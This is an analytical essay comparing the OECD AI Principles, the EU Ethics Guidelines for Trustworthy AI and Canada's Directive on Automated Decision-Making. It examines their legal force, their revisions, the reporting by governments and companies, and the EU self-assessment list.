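# The OECD AI Principles, the EU Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI and Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making: what they require and whether they change how AI is built

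## Soft and hard governance, and the three documents in brief

The OECD AI Principles, the EU Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI and Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making all date from the spring of 2019 and set out how organisations should build and use artificial intelligence. The Principles are a recommendation from an intergovernmental organisation to governments. The Guidelines are advice from a group of experts to anyone who develops or uses AI in Europe. The Directive is an internal rule of the Canadian federal government and the only one of the three that is binding.

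The three documents appeared when many organisations were publishing ethics guidelines for AI. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, found 84 documents with ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88 per cent of them from after 2016. Private companies (19 documents) and government agencies (18) had issued the most. The AI Ethics Lab in Boston later counted 117 documents for the years 2015 to 2020, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021).

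### Who issued them, and what follows from ignoring them

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries that compare and coordinate their policies. Its Council, meeting at ministerial level, adopted the Principles on 22 May 2019 as part of the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The Council recommends that the governments that endorse the text, known as Adherents, promote and implement five principles, and it "calls on" everyone who plays an active part in building or running AI to do the same. A Recommendation creates no legal duty, unlike a Council Decision, which binds every member that does not abstain. The OECD describes a Recommendation as a political commitment that Adherents are expected to do their best to meet.

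A government that ignores the Principles therefore faces no penalty. At most, it risks some embarrassment when the responsible OECD committee reports to the Council on implementation. The committee must do this within five years of a revision and at least every ten years after that. Companies risk even less because they never endorsed the Principles.

The Guidelines were written by the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, 52 experts whom the European Commission had appointed the year before. They are meant for developers, suppliers and users of AI, public or private. An expert group has no power to make law, and in *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the communication that accompanied the Guidelines, the Commission called them non-binding and confirmed that they create no new legal obligations. A developer therefore faces no penalty for ignoring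 the Guidelines themselves but, as the Commission also pointed out, existing EU law covers some of the same ground. A developer who disregards what they say about privacy may well be breaking the General Data Protection Regulation, and can be fined for that.

Canada's Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that oversees federal spending and administration. It issued the Directive for departments that use software to make, or help to make, decisions affecting people's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as those on benefit claims or entry to the country. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* places the duties on an identifiable official, normally the Assistant Deputy Minister in charge of the programme that uses the system. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the rule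 covers about 97 federal institutions. It does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes, or private companies, unless those companies sell to a department that has to comply.

An official who ignores the Directive can face administrative consequences. The Directive leaves the details to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Framework for the Management of Compliance* (2010), which covers all the Board's rules. The Framework's examples for individuals range from conversation and coaching to reprimand, suspension, lost performance pay and dismissal. A department may have to report more often, accept conditions on its funding or, at the extreme, have its funding frozen. Senior officials choose the response, taking into account the harm done, the department's record and whether anyone broke the rule on purpose. A department that cannot meet a requirement may apply in advance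 for an exception.

The listed consequences all occur inside government, and none gives anything to the person affected by the system's decision. The Directive does, however, require departments to provide that person with any available means of challenging the decision.

### Soft and hard as a matter of degree

Lawyers would call the Principles and the Guidelines soft instruments because they state expected conduct but create no legal duty to comply and no penalty for not complying. A hard instrument creates duties that an authority can enforce. Writers on AI ethics often define hard governance by public enforcement. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), for example, follows the philosopher Luciano Floridi in treating rules that public institutions enforce as hard governance, and flexible conduct and social norms outside the law as soft. The Directive fits neither category well, because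 a public institution enforces it, but only against other parts of the same government.

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), a paper on international law, offers a finer scale by dividing the hardness of a rule into three properties. *Obligation* is how strongly the rule legally binds those it addresses. *Precision* is how clearly the rule defines the conduct it requires or forbids. *Delegation* is how much authority third parties, such as courts, have to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes about it. Each can be high while the others are low.

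Driving shows how they come apart. "Do not drive recklessly" is a legal duty, yet nobody can read off from those words whether 45 miles an hour on a wet road is a breach. An advisory sign before a bend that shows 30 is the other way round. It is exact to the mile, and in many countries it is no offence in itself to go faster. An ordinary speed limit of 50 is both binding and exact. (Exactness should not be confused with strictness. As Abbott and colleagues remark, "drive slowly" may produce slower traffic than a limit of 55 if most drivers would have done 50 anyway.)

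The rule against reckless driving is vague, but it works because police and courts apply it case by case, and their decisions gradually clarify what "recklessly" means. Abbott and colleagues put the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, in the same class because its wording is vague but strong courts make it nearly as hard as law gets in practice. Without courts, drivers would judge their own recklessness. This is the normal situation in international affairs, where the actors a vague norm is supposed to govern usually interpret it themselves.

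The framework was designed for agreements between states, but its model of hard law is the domestic statute, so it applies fairly easily to all three documents. The Principles and the Guidelines rank near the bottom for obligation. Abbott and colleagues place recommendations and guidelines there as a class, and one of their examples is another OECD text, the guidelines for multinational enterprises. The Principles are also imprecise. Their passage on transparency calls for information "appropriate to the context", so a company can argue that almost any disclosure is enough, and no tribunal exists to rule otherwise. The Guidelines are somewhat more precise because they come with a list of self-assessment questions, though developers assess their own answers.

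The Directive scores higher on obligation and, in places, on precision. Its requirement that departments publish an Impact Assessment, the mandatory questionnaire that grades a system's risk, before putting the system into use is precise, but its requirement that they give applicants a "meaningful" explanation is open to argument. The Directive is weakest on delegation. The Treasury Board made the rule, and its own secretariat interprets it. When a department breaks the rule, the first person expected to put things right is that department's deputy head, its most senior civil servant. Treasury Board officials may order a review or refer a serious case to the Auditor General, who reports to Parliament. This allows for outside scrutiny, but falls far short of a court that any affected person can approach.

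Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of their definition. Had they included it, nobody could have used the scale to test whether harder rules get more compliance. A document's position on the three dimensions therefore isn't enough to predict what the document will change. A voluntary text with exact wording might change more than a binding one that nobody checks.

### The case for soft instruments and the case against

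Supporters of soft governance first point to its speed. The Commission established the Expert Group in June 2018 and had its Guidelines nine months later (Smuha, 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*), while the EU's binding AI Act did not follow until 2024. Soft texts are also easier to correct. When the OECD updated its definition of an AI system in 2023, the Council adopted the new wording 23 days after the committee had approved a draft. Soft wording also makes agreement possible among governments that would be unlikely to sign a treaty together. Abbott and colleagues observe that states often resort to it where they dispute the norms and guard their sovereignty. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) counts 47 Adherents to the OECD Recommendation, and a month after its adoption the leaders of the G20, which includes the United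 States, China and Russia, welcomed a set of principles based on it. Finally, a soft text can prepare the way for a hard one. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights turned ideas from the aspirational Universal Declaration of Human Rights into binding obligations. *Artificial intelligence and the Gulf Cooperation Council workforce* (2025) calls the AI guidance of the Gulf states "proto-statutes" because it accustoms companies, lawyers and auditors to duties that a legislature may impose later.

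A person harmed by an AI system, however, cannot win damages in court for a breach of the Guidelines, and no regulator will fine anyone for one. Organisations can also comply selectively, keeping only the commitments that are easiest to meet, and having many texts to choose from helps them do so. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), which cites a survey of more than 600 soft-law programmes on AI, describes the result as overlapping and competing efforts. The Gulf study gives the hypothetical example of a start-up with a medical-diagnosis model that cannot tell which of several documents takes precedence and may settle for the least demanding reading. It also finds that many codes demand transparency without setting out an audit procedure, which leaves compliance teams with a goal but nothing to check. Binding rules can be vague too. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose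 AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined rules on general-purpose AI in the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models. Only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law, and definitions clustered in guidance and strategy papers, where they have little effect. The harshest criticism of soft governance is that it allows ethics washing, in which an organisation publishes commitments to look responsible, or to keep regulation away, and carries on as before.

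These two arguments are partly about different stages. Speed and wide agreement help to produce a text, while the missing remedies matter later, when somebody has a reason not to follow it. A critic can accept both advantages and still doubt that the text changes anything.

### Three meanings of "effect"

Part of the disagreement over whether such documents work comes from the word "effect", which people use for at least three different things.

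One is an effect on other rules. A legislature or standards body takes wording or ideas from the soft text. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of the EU, which based the AI Act's definition of an AI system on the OECD's. Less obviously, courts could use a soft text too. A court that has to decide whether a company behaved as a careful company would needs a standard for comparison, and a well-known guideline could provide one. The guideline can then help define an existing duty without creating a new one. Effects on rules are the easiest to document because anyone can compare the two texts, but the comparison cannot establish whether the legislators would have written much the same thing without the earlier document.

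An effect on an organisation's procedures is a change in how people there work, such as when a company appoints an ethics board or adds a review before each release. Canadian departments have to publish their Impact Assessments, so outsiders can at least count and read them. The evidence for private companies is largely what they and their staff report, and both have reasons to report favourably. Procedures take time and money, so adopting them is a real change in conduct, but an ethics board may still approve everything put before it.

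The remaining sense is that the document changes the system itself, because developers drop a feature, gather better training data, or give a human a decision that software would otherwise have made. This is the effect that matters to the people the system affects, but it is also the hardest to observe, since it requires a comparison with the system the same team would have built without the document. Researchers can approximate the comparison by showing a code of ethics to some developers and not to others, but a short experimental task is a rather poor substitute for a year of work under deadlines.

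Evidence for one of these effects is weak evidence for the others. For example, a bank might use software to score loan applicants. If the financial regulator copies a sentence on transparency from the Principles into its handbook, the bank might introduce a form on which its modelling team describes how the score works. The rules and procedures would then have changed, but the software may still refuse the same applicants. Alternatively, if an engineer reads the Guidelines, rechecks the training data and corrects a fault in it, some of the refusals could change without any new rule or form.

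## The OECD AI Principles: text, revisions and reporting by governments

The Council made its recommendation on AI under Article 5(b) of the OECD's founding convention. The recommendation is not binding, and its wording reflects this. The Council "recommends", "calls on" and "invites", but it "instructs" only its own Digital Policy Committee, which has to write practical guidance, run a forum for exchanging experience and report back.

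An informal group of more than 50 experts from government, business, trade unions, civil society and universities did the preparatory work for the Principles in four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee approved a draft the following month. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, a commentary on the later revision, presents the non-binding form as a strength because governments in very different countries can adapt the Principles at a pace they can manage. But a government can also do very little under non-binding Principles, so their effect depends a good deal on how exact the wording is.

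### The five principles

The Council last revised the text on 3 May 2024, mainly in response to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Most of the text addresses "AI actors", the people and organisations with an active part in a system's life, from its designers to its operators.

The principle on inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being applies more widely, to all "stakeholders". They should pursue outcomes that benefit people and the planet, such as enhancing creativity, reducing inequality and protecting the natural environment. It is hard to see how anyone could breach this. If a company's software raises output and puts clerks out of work, the company can cite growth and its critics can cite inequality, both from the same sentence. (Since the OECD counts people affected by AI as stakeholders, the text also asks a refused loan applicant to practise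 "responsible stewardship", which can hardly be the intention.)

The principle on the rule of law, human rights and democratic values calls on AI actors to respect a long list of values, including non-discrimination, privacy and labour rights, and to put safeguards such as human oversight in place. Much of the list is already law in most adhering countries. The Council leaves open how to weigh these values against each other. In 2024 it added that AI actors should address misinformation and disinformation amplified by AI while respecting freedom of expression, so a platform could cite the passage to justify either deleting a dubious video or leaving it up. The revision also extended the safeguards to misuse and to uses outside a system's intended purpose. The developer of a voice-cloning tool for film dubbing should therefore also consider its use for fraud, although the text does not specify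 how far that responsibility goes.

The revision extended the transparency principle's plain explanation to more people but made it conditional. The *Report on the Implementation of the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (OECD, 2024) reprints the 2019 wording, under which people adversely affected by a system should be able to challenge the result using "plain and easy-to-understand information" about the factors and logic behind it. The plain explanation is now for everyone the system affects and also covers the sources of the data, but AI actors need provide it only "where feasible and useful". A bank with a complicated scoring model can therefore more easily justify not giving one. People adversely affected should still receive information that enables them to challenge the output, but the text no longer specifies that this information be plain or cover the factors and logic.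 The revision also asks AI actors to make a system's capabilities and limitations known, which is probably the easiest of these requests to meet.

Under the principle on robustness, security and safety, a system should function appropriately in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions, without posing "unreasonable" risks. No court applies the Principles, so rulings do not clarify what "unreasonable" means, as they do in cases about defective products. In 2024 the Council added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. Mechanisms for this should exist "as appropriate", so the operator decides whether a system needs an off switch. The implementation report links this addition to the debate about humans losing control of AI, a key topic at the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom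 hosted in November 2023. The Council also added that AI actors should, "where technically feasible", support information integrity, which is roughly people's ability to find accurate information from a range of sources.

In 2019 the accountability principle was a single sentence stating that AI actors should be accountable for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other principles. The Council has since moved traceability and risk management into it from the principle on safety, because both are relevant to all five principles. Traceability means keeping records of datasets, processes and decisions so that somebody can later analyse an output or respond to an inquiry. Risk management should be systematic and cover every phase of a system's life. The Council also added responsible business conduct, the OECD's term for a company's efforts to avoid and address harm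 from its own operations and its business relationships, and included labour and intellectual property rights in the list of risks. In the same passage it changed "bias" to "harmful bias". The change is sensible because not every statistical skew is unfair to somebody, but it lets companies argue that a particular bias is not harmful. The text still does not specify to whom AI actors are accountable.

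The phrase "consistent with the state of the art", or a near variant, occurs four times in the five principles. Its advantage is that expectations rise as techniques improve, without anyone having to amend the text. But under the Principles, the company itself normally judges what the state of the art is.

### The five recommendations to governments

The second half of the text applies only to governments, and its wording is even weaker. Governments "should consider" long-term public investment in research and encourage private investment, including in open-source tools and open datasets. A government could arguably comply by considering such investment without spending anything. On infrastructure, governments should foster access to data, computing power and networks, and consider arrangements such as data trusts, in which trustees manage data on behalf of the people or organisations that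 supplied it.

The recommendation on policy comes closest to regulation. Governments should make it easier to move trustworthy AI from research into use, consider controlled environments for testing it, and review their rules "to encourage innovation and competition for trustworthy AI". The 2024 revision added outcome-based approaches, which set the result a company must achieve but let it choose the method. It also added cooperation to make different countries' rules compatible. Under the recommendation on work, governments should teach people to use AI and provide training and, explicitly since 2024, social protection to those who lose their jobs. The last recommendation covers international cooperation, technical standards and comparable indicators for measuring progress.

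None of the five calls for a law on AI, a new regulator or a ban on any use. Several mainly call on governments to promote AI. A finance ministry that pays for a supercomputer is implementing the Recommendation just as much as a labour ministry that restricts the monitoring of staff, which affects what the OECD's statistics can show.

### The definition of an AI system

The Council had already changed the definition of an AI system in November 2023. An AI system is now any machine-based system that has explicit or implicit objectives and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, can influence physical or virtual environments. Systems vary in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment.

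The 2019 version referred to "human-defined objectives", which fits a route planner that minimises travel time but fits a chatbot less well, because a chatbot's objectives are largely implicit in the examples it learnt from. The OECD says it also wanted to cover generative AI (hence the word "content"), to make clear that input can come from machines as well as people, and to reflect that some systems keep changing after release. It also replaced "real" environments with "physical" ones.

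The important word is "infers", because it has to separate AI from ordinary software. A spreadsheet that adds up points from a fixed table is outside the definition on most readings, while a model that learnt from thousands of past cases is inside. A formula whose weights a statistician estimated once, ten years ago, is harder to place. The distinction matters very little in the Recommendation but can matter a great deal in binding law. According to the implementation report, the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both adopted the 2023 version of the definition. The EU's legislators made small changes, such as moving autonomy and adaptiveness from a separate sentence into the definition. Whether a company's product "infers" now helps determine whether the Act applies to it in Europe.

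The OECD also names Japan and the United States among the jurisdictions that have taken up its definitions. The implementation report gives a looser example for the United States, where the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, used the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems in its voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

Canada adheres to the Recommendation, but its Directive applies to automated decision systems rather than to AI systems as the OECD defines them. An automated decision system is any technology that assists or replaces a human decision-maker's judgment, with or without machine learning, so a spreadsheet with a fixed table could count. A department therefore cannot avoid the Directive by arguing that its software is not AI, whereas a company might avoid the AI Act's requirements that way.

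### What governments report, and what the numbers can show

Forty-two governments adopted the OECD AI Principles in May 2019. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists the 36 OECD members at the time, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. By December 2023 there were 46 adhering governments, made up of the 38 current OECD members and eight others, including Egypt, Singapore and Ukraine. The OECD's 2024 figure of 47 includes the European Union. Saudi Arabia has since joined and is one of ten non-member adherents, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *Kingdom Joins OECD Recommendation on AI, First International Standard in Field*. By that count, the 2026 total is 48 governments, or 49 Adherents with the EU.

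The OECD tracks what adhering governments do mainly through a survey it began in 2020. Twice a year it invites official contacts in some 70 jurisdictions to enter their AI policies in a database, with a description, the budget and the target group. Anyone can search the results on the OECD.AI Policy Observatory website. The committee's implementation report to the Council in April 2024 relied heavily on this database, which then held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. The 46 adhering governments and the EU had reported 850 of them. Forty-one Adherents had a national AI strategy and three more were preparing one, whereas only a few countries had one in 2017. The committee concluded that Adherents were implementing the Recommendation.

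The numbers support a weaker claim than that, because they count policies that governments choose to report, and many of these promote AI. About 400 initiatives came under the recommendation on digital infrastructure and about 290 under the one on research. Examples include a Danish project to support language models and Portugal's use of AI against illegal fishing. A country that wanted a strong AI industry would probably have adopted many of these policies without the OECD Recommendation.

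Some of the examples cannot be effects of the Principles because they are older. The report cites Canada's Directive as an example of progress on both transparency and safety, but the Directive took effect in April 2019, a month before the Council adopted the Principles. The report also lists France's law on the transparency of government algorithms and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which both date from 2016. Other examples were still bills. In such cases, the report shows only that a country's policy agrees with the Principles, which is easy to achieve when the Principles are so broad.

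The Recommendation's Adherents and the EU had reported about 18 initiatives each on average, compared with about seven for the other jurisdictions in the database. The difference may not be due to the Recommendation, since most Adherents are rich countries with large administrations and would presumably report more in any case. The assessment is also not independent, because the committee that wrote the report consists of government representatives. It found that "evidence indicates progress" under one principle after another without specifying what a lack of progress would have looked like. It did admit that governments needed to do more to monitor AI's effect on jobs, and that mechanisms for evaluating national strategies were still rare.

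The better evidence comes from governments that used the text itself. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye told the OECD that their national strategies draw on the Principles, and Denmark and Ireland put them into guidelines for their public sectors. These are effects on other policy documents, and the survey did not measure how many AI systems in Denmark or Ireland work differently as a result.

In December 2023 the OECD also sent its government delegates a questionnaire. Most of those who replied were positive, saying the Principles had given them a foundation for national policy and helped them align with other countries. Some Adherents reported difficulties, mainly in turning the values-based principles into practical measures, because the wording is so general and broad. They also mentioned a lack of technical knowledge and money. The sample was probably small, since the report's two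 charts of the answers are based on seventeen and seven responses. Still, the complaint about wording is significant because it came from governments that had endorsed the text, some of which had helped write it. The general wording made agreement possible in 2019, but it left each government to work out alone what the principles meant in practice.

Respondents asked for detailed guidelines, technical standards, certification and benchmarks. One wanted more work on whether the Principles are effective, especially against the risks of the most advanced systems. The 2024 revision only partly met these requests, because it did more to add subjects than to make the Principles more precise. The OECD has since introduced an index of countries' progress in implementing the Recommendation. It also runs a monitor that collects press reports of harm from AI. The monitor at least covers what systems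 do, but the press reports only some failures, and readers cannot tell from a list of failures which ones a better national policy would have prevented.

### Reporting by companies

The Principles also address companies, but the survey of national policies collects no information from them. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, launched the Hiroshima AI Process and agreed a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code builds on the Principles and contains eleven actions, such as identifying risks, publishing reports and helping people recognise AI-generated content. The G7 then asked the OECD for a way to monitor how organisations use the code. After a pilot in 2024, the OECD opened a reporting framework in February 2025, through which companies can report by answering 39 questions in seven sections.

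*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), an outside review of reporting under the Hiroshima process (HAIP), found that 24 organisations had reported by late November 2025. Nine were Japanese, seven were American, Canada and Germany had two each, and Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea had one each. Eighteen had at least 250 employees. Participants included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Fujitsu, NTT and Salesforce. Developers in China cannot take part, because participants must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, an allied group of governments, or that adheres to the Recommendation.

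The OECD checks that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but not whether the answers are true. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, organisations attest to the accuracy of their own reports, and a place on the public list is neither an endorsement nor a certificate. The OECD can remove an organisation that gave false information or acted contrary to its own report, but somebody else would usually have to discover the problem.

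The OECD's own analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covered the first 20 reports and was fairly favourable. In September 2025 the OECD (2025) announced that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail.

Bogen and colleagues were more sceptical. They read all 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses from researchers, companies, policymakers and campaigners, and conducted interviews. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages and were hard to compare. Thirteen described the whole company, ten mixed company policy with particular models, and one focused on specific models. Most answers did not clearly separate what an organisation already did from what it planned to do. Companies described their safety tests but rarely gave an error rate or a benchmark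 score, partly because many questions asked whether an organisation does something, and a company could answer yes without explaining how. Some leading model developers relied on links to policies on their own websites, which they can rewrite at any time. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies under the closest public scrutiny, with the most staff to answer, may give less detail.

The two analyses are compatible, because the OECD summarised what companies wrote while Bogen and colleagues asked whether a reader could check it. Together they show which practices companies are willing to claim in public. That has some value, because a customer or journalist can hold a company to a published claim. Reporting may also affect procedures. According to *Reporting Framework*, by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, participants found that the exercise improved coordination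 inside their organisations, though this is also self-reported.

The OECD launched a second version on 28 May 2026. It has separate questions for model developers, application developers and organisations that only deploy AI, and it combines tick boxes with free text, which should make comparison easier. Bogen and colleagues had recommended changes of both kinds in January. More than 50 organisations, including Amazon, Mistral AI, OpenAI and a preparatory school, had pledged to use the new version by the time the OECD (2026) announced it. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, 31 reports arrived between June and September, compared with 25 in all of 2025. The organisations that report are still a tiny part of the industry.

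The new format yields more usable figures. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published in December 2026, reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Twenty of the 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents. Only eight describe assessing the whole setup, including the underlying model and the tools, data and other systems an agent can access. Organisations that volunteer for such a survey are probably more careful than average, so the share across the industry may well be lower, though some respondents may do more than they reported.

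Adherents had also asked for guidance on due diligence, the process by which a company looks for harm it might cause and deals with it. The OECD (2026) provided this in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which appeared on 19 February 2026. It covers suppliers of data, computing power and capital, companies that build and run AI systems, and companies in any sector that use them. They should work through six steps:

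1. Build responsible conduct into policies and management.
2. Identify and assess actual and possible harm.
3. Stop, prevent or reduce it.
4. Track the results.
5. Communicate what the company has done.
6. Provide a remedy, or cooperate in one, where appropriate.

This guidance is much more practical than the Principles, although it remains voluntary and the OECD stresses that its examples are not a checklist. OECD Watch had campaigned with unions and other civil society groups for a stronger text. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, it says the guidance is useful but is disappointed that it fails to identify many of the risks to people and the environment.

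The guidance may add most on remedies. The OECD observes that other frameworks for AI risk cover them less fully, and the Principles mention only the chance to challenge an output. The guidance also applies the OECD's older guidelines for multinational enterprises to AI. Each government that adheres to those guidelines must maintain a National Contact Point, an office that hears complaints about companies and offers mediation. Someone harmed by a multinational's AI system could take a case there without going to court. The office can publish its findings and recommend changes, but it cannot order the company to pay compensation.

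## The EU Ethics Guidelines and their self-assessment list

Some governments told the OECD that its principles were worded too generally to turn into practical measures. The EU Guidelines start from principles that are about as general, but the Expert Group then wrote questions that a team can answer about its own system.

The group's members came from companies, universities and civil society. The chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, also sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP. The group's tasks were to write ethics guidelines and then to advise the Commission on policy and investment, including regulation. It published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) on 18 December, received more than 500 comments and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. Between the two versions, it cut the principles from five to four and the requirements from ten to seven. It dropped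 the principle of beneficence, the idea that AI should do good, though some of this survives in the requirement on societal and environmental well-being.

### Components, principles and requirements

The Guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. A lawful system complies with all applicable law, and an ethical one also respects values that the law may not cover. A robust system works reliably, both technically and in its social setting, because well-meant software can still do harm. The Guidelines cover only ethics and robustness. The Expert Group assumes that developers obey the law and gives no advice on how to do so, so a team can answer every question in the assessment list carefully and still break the law. The Expert Group also states that nothing in the Guidelines or their questions creates legal rights or obligations towards third parties. The European Commission's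 *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* repeats this disclaimer.

The group derives its four principles from the fundamental rights in EU law. Under *respect for human autonomy*, people who deal with an AI system should remain able to make their own decisions, and the system should not coerce, deceive or manipulate them. *Prevention of harm* covers mental as well as physical harm and calls for special attention to vulnerable people and to unequal relationships, such as the one between employer and employee. *Fairness* concerns both results and procedure. Benefits and burdens should be shared justly, without unfair bias, and people should be able to contest a decision and seek redress.

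*Explicability* means that developers are open about what a system is for and what it can do, and that they can explain its decisions, as far as possible, to the people affected. Nobody can fully explain the output of some models. For these, the group suggests other measures, such as keeping records that let an auditor trace what happened. Sabine Köszegi, a group member from the Technical University of Vienna, told the journalists Klöver and Fanta in *No red lines* that the work had above all shown how much more research explainability needs.

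The seven requirements turn these principles into properties of a system and of the organisation behind it. The definitions below follow the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The questions are shortened from the later Assessment List. *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham, 2023) reprints all but the last of them.

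| Requirement | What it means | One of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed decisions, and somebody can supervise the system. | Is there a way to abort an operation safely? |
| Technical robustness and safety | The system is secure, accurate and reliable, with a fallback plan if something goes wrong. | Did you define risks and risk levels for each use? |
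| Privacy and data governance | The organisation protects personal data, checks its quality and controls access to it. | Can people flag privacy problems? |
| Transparency | People know they are dealing with AI and what its limits are, and the organisation can trace and explain decisions. | Can you trace which data led to a decision? |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to everyone, and its developers involve the people it concerns. | Do you have procedures against unfair bias? |
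| Societal and environmental well-being | The system benefits society, including future generations, and is sustainable. | Could the system harm the environment? |
| Accountability | Somebody is responsible for the results, auditors can examine the system, and people harmed can obtain redress. | Have you considered an ethics review board? |

The group acknowledges that its principles can conflict and offers no fixed way to resolve the conflicts. Its example is predictive policing, which may prevent harm but may also require surveillance that restricts people's liberty and privacy. Developers should reason about such conflicts from evidence, record the trade-off they choose and keep reviewing it. Some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and may not be weighed against other benefits. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the developer should not proceed with the system in that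 form. The weakness is that the developer also decides whether a trade-off is acceptable, and a police force that has already paid for forecasting software will probably decide that it is.

### The pilot and what changed

The Expert Group ended the Guidelines with a trial version of the questions. The pilot ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019, and more than 350 stakeholders took part. They could complete an online survey or post examples of good practice on the European AI Alliance, the Commission's discussion forum. According to DataEthics' *New assessment list for trustworthy AI*, the survey had separate questionnaires for technical and non-technical people, and the group also held fifty in-depth interviews with selected companies. The participants volunteered, so they were probably more interested in AI ethics than the average developer.

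Their criticism concerned feasibility, content, structure and how the questions related to existing rules and good practice. *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, sets out changes that suggest what people had disliked. The group shortened the list, made the wording consistent and removed duplicate questions. It cut adjectives that readers could interpret differently and separated legal obligations from recommendations. It also added jumps so that, for example, a team whose system holds no personal data can skip the questions on handling it.

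The result was the Assessment List of 17 July 2020, available as a document and as a free web tool built by the Insight Centre for Data Analytics in Ireland. The number of questions depends on how one counts the sub-questions. *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, a paper on AI in hospitals, counts 63. The numbering in a Swedish case study gives 69 main questions, 21 of them on robustness and safety.

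The group recommends that a mixed team answer the questions, including developers, lawyers, managers, the people who buy the system and the staff who will work with it. Some answers only describe the system, some trigger recommendations, and others are the team's ratings of its own compliance. The web tool then draws a diagram with one score for each requirement and lists recommendations. Radclyffe and colleagues point out that users cannot see how much each answer contributes to the scores, or how the tool uses text answers. A team whose transparency score rises from three to four may therefore struggle to work out why.

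### Human agency and oversight, from principle to question

In the Guidelines, the requirement of human agency and oversight follows from respect for human autonomy and has three parts: fundamental rights, human agency and human oversight. The Assessment List keeps the questions on agency and oversight in this section but moves fundamental rights into a separate assessment that a team should complete beforehand. That assessment covers discrimination, children's rights, data protection and freedom of expression, among other topics. Radclyffe and colleagues object that private companies rarely carry out such assessments and that skipping one, or doing badly in it, has no significant effect on the score. Teams can therefore leave out the most serious problems a system could cause more easily than any others.

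Suppose a company is developing software that ranks pupils by how much they would benefit from extra tutoring, and teachers then decide who gets it. The first of the List's six questions on agency is whether the system guides human decisions that affect people. This system does, so the team has to consider whether the people involved know that an algorithm played a part. The List distinguishes "end-users", here the teachers, from "subjects", here the pupils. A team that had planned a training session for teachers might notice that nobody was going to inform the parents.

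Another question is whether teachers could rely too much on the system, and whether the company has a procedure to prevent this. The question is sensible because a teacher with thirty pupils and ten places may just accept the top ten names. The remaining questions concern confusion between humans and machines, other unintended interference with people's decisions, simulated social interaction, and the risk of attachment, addiction or manipulation. Most of these matter more for a chatbot, so the team can move past them quickly.

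The first of the five questions on oversight is about its form. With a *human in the loop*, a person can intervene in every decision. A *human on the loop* intervenes in the design and monitors the system while it runs. A *human in command* oversees the system's activity as a whole and can decide not to use it at all. The tutoring software nominally has teachers in the loop. The other four questions are whether the people responsible have been trained in oversight, whether the team could detect and respond to harmful effects, whether somebody can safely stop an operation, and whether the team has taken extra measures if the system learns by itself or acts autonomously.

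A conscientious team could learn a good deal from this, for example that it has no way to find out that the ranking consistently overlooks quiet pupils. But most of the questions are about whether a measure exists, and few are about how well it works. The company could cite page 40 of the manual, which advises teachers to use their own judgment, as its procedure against over-reliance, without finding out how often teachers depart from the ranking or whether they have time to. There is no minimum score, and the group allows organisations to leave out elements that do not suit their sector. *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine* argues that yes-or-no answers are not enough and that designers should justify the measures they chose. The web tool accepts such justifications but does not require them to be good.

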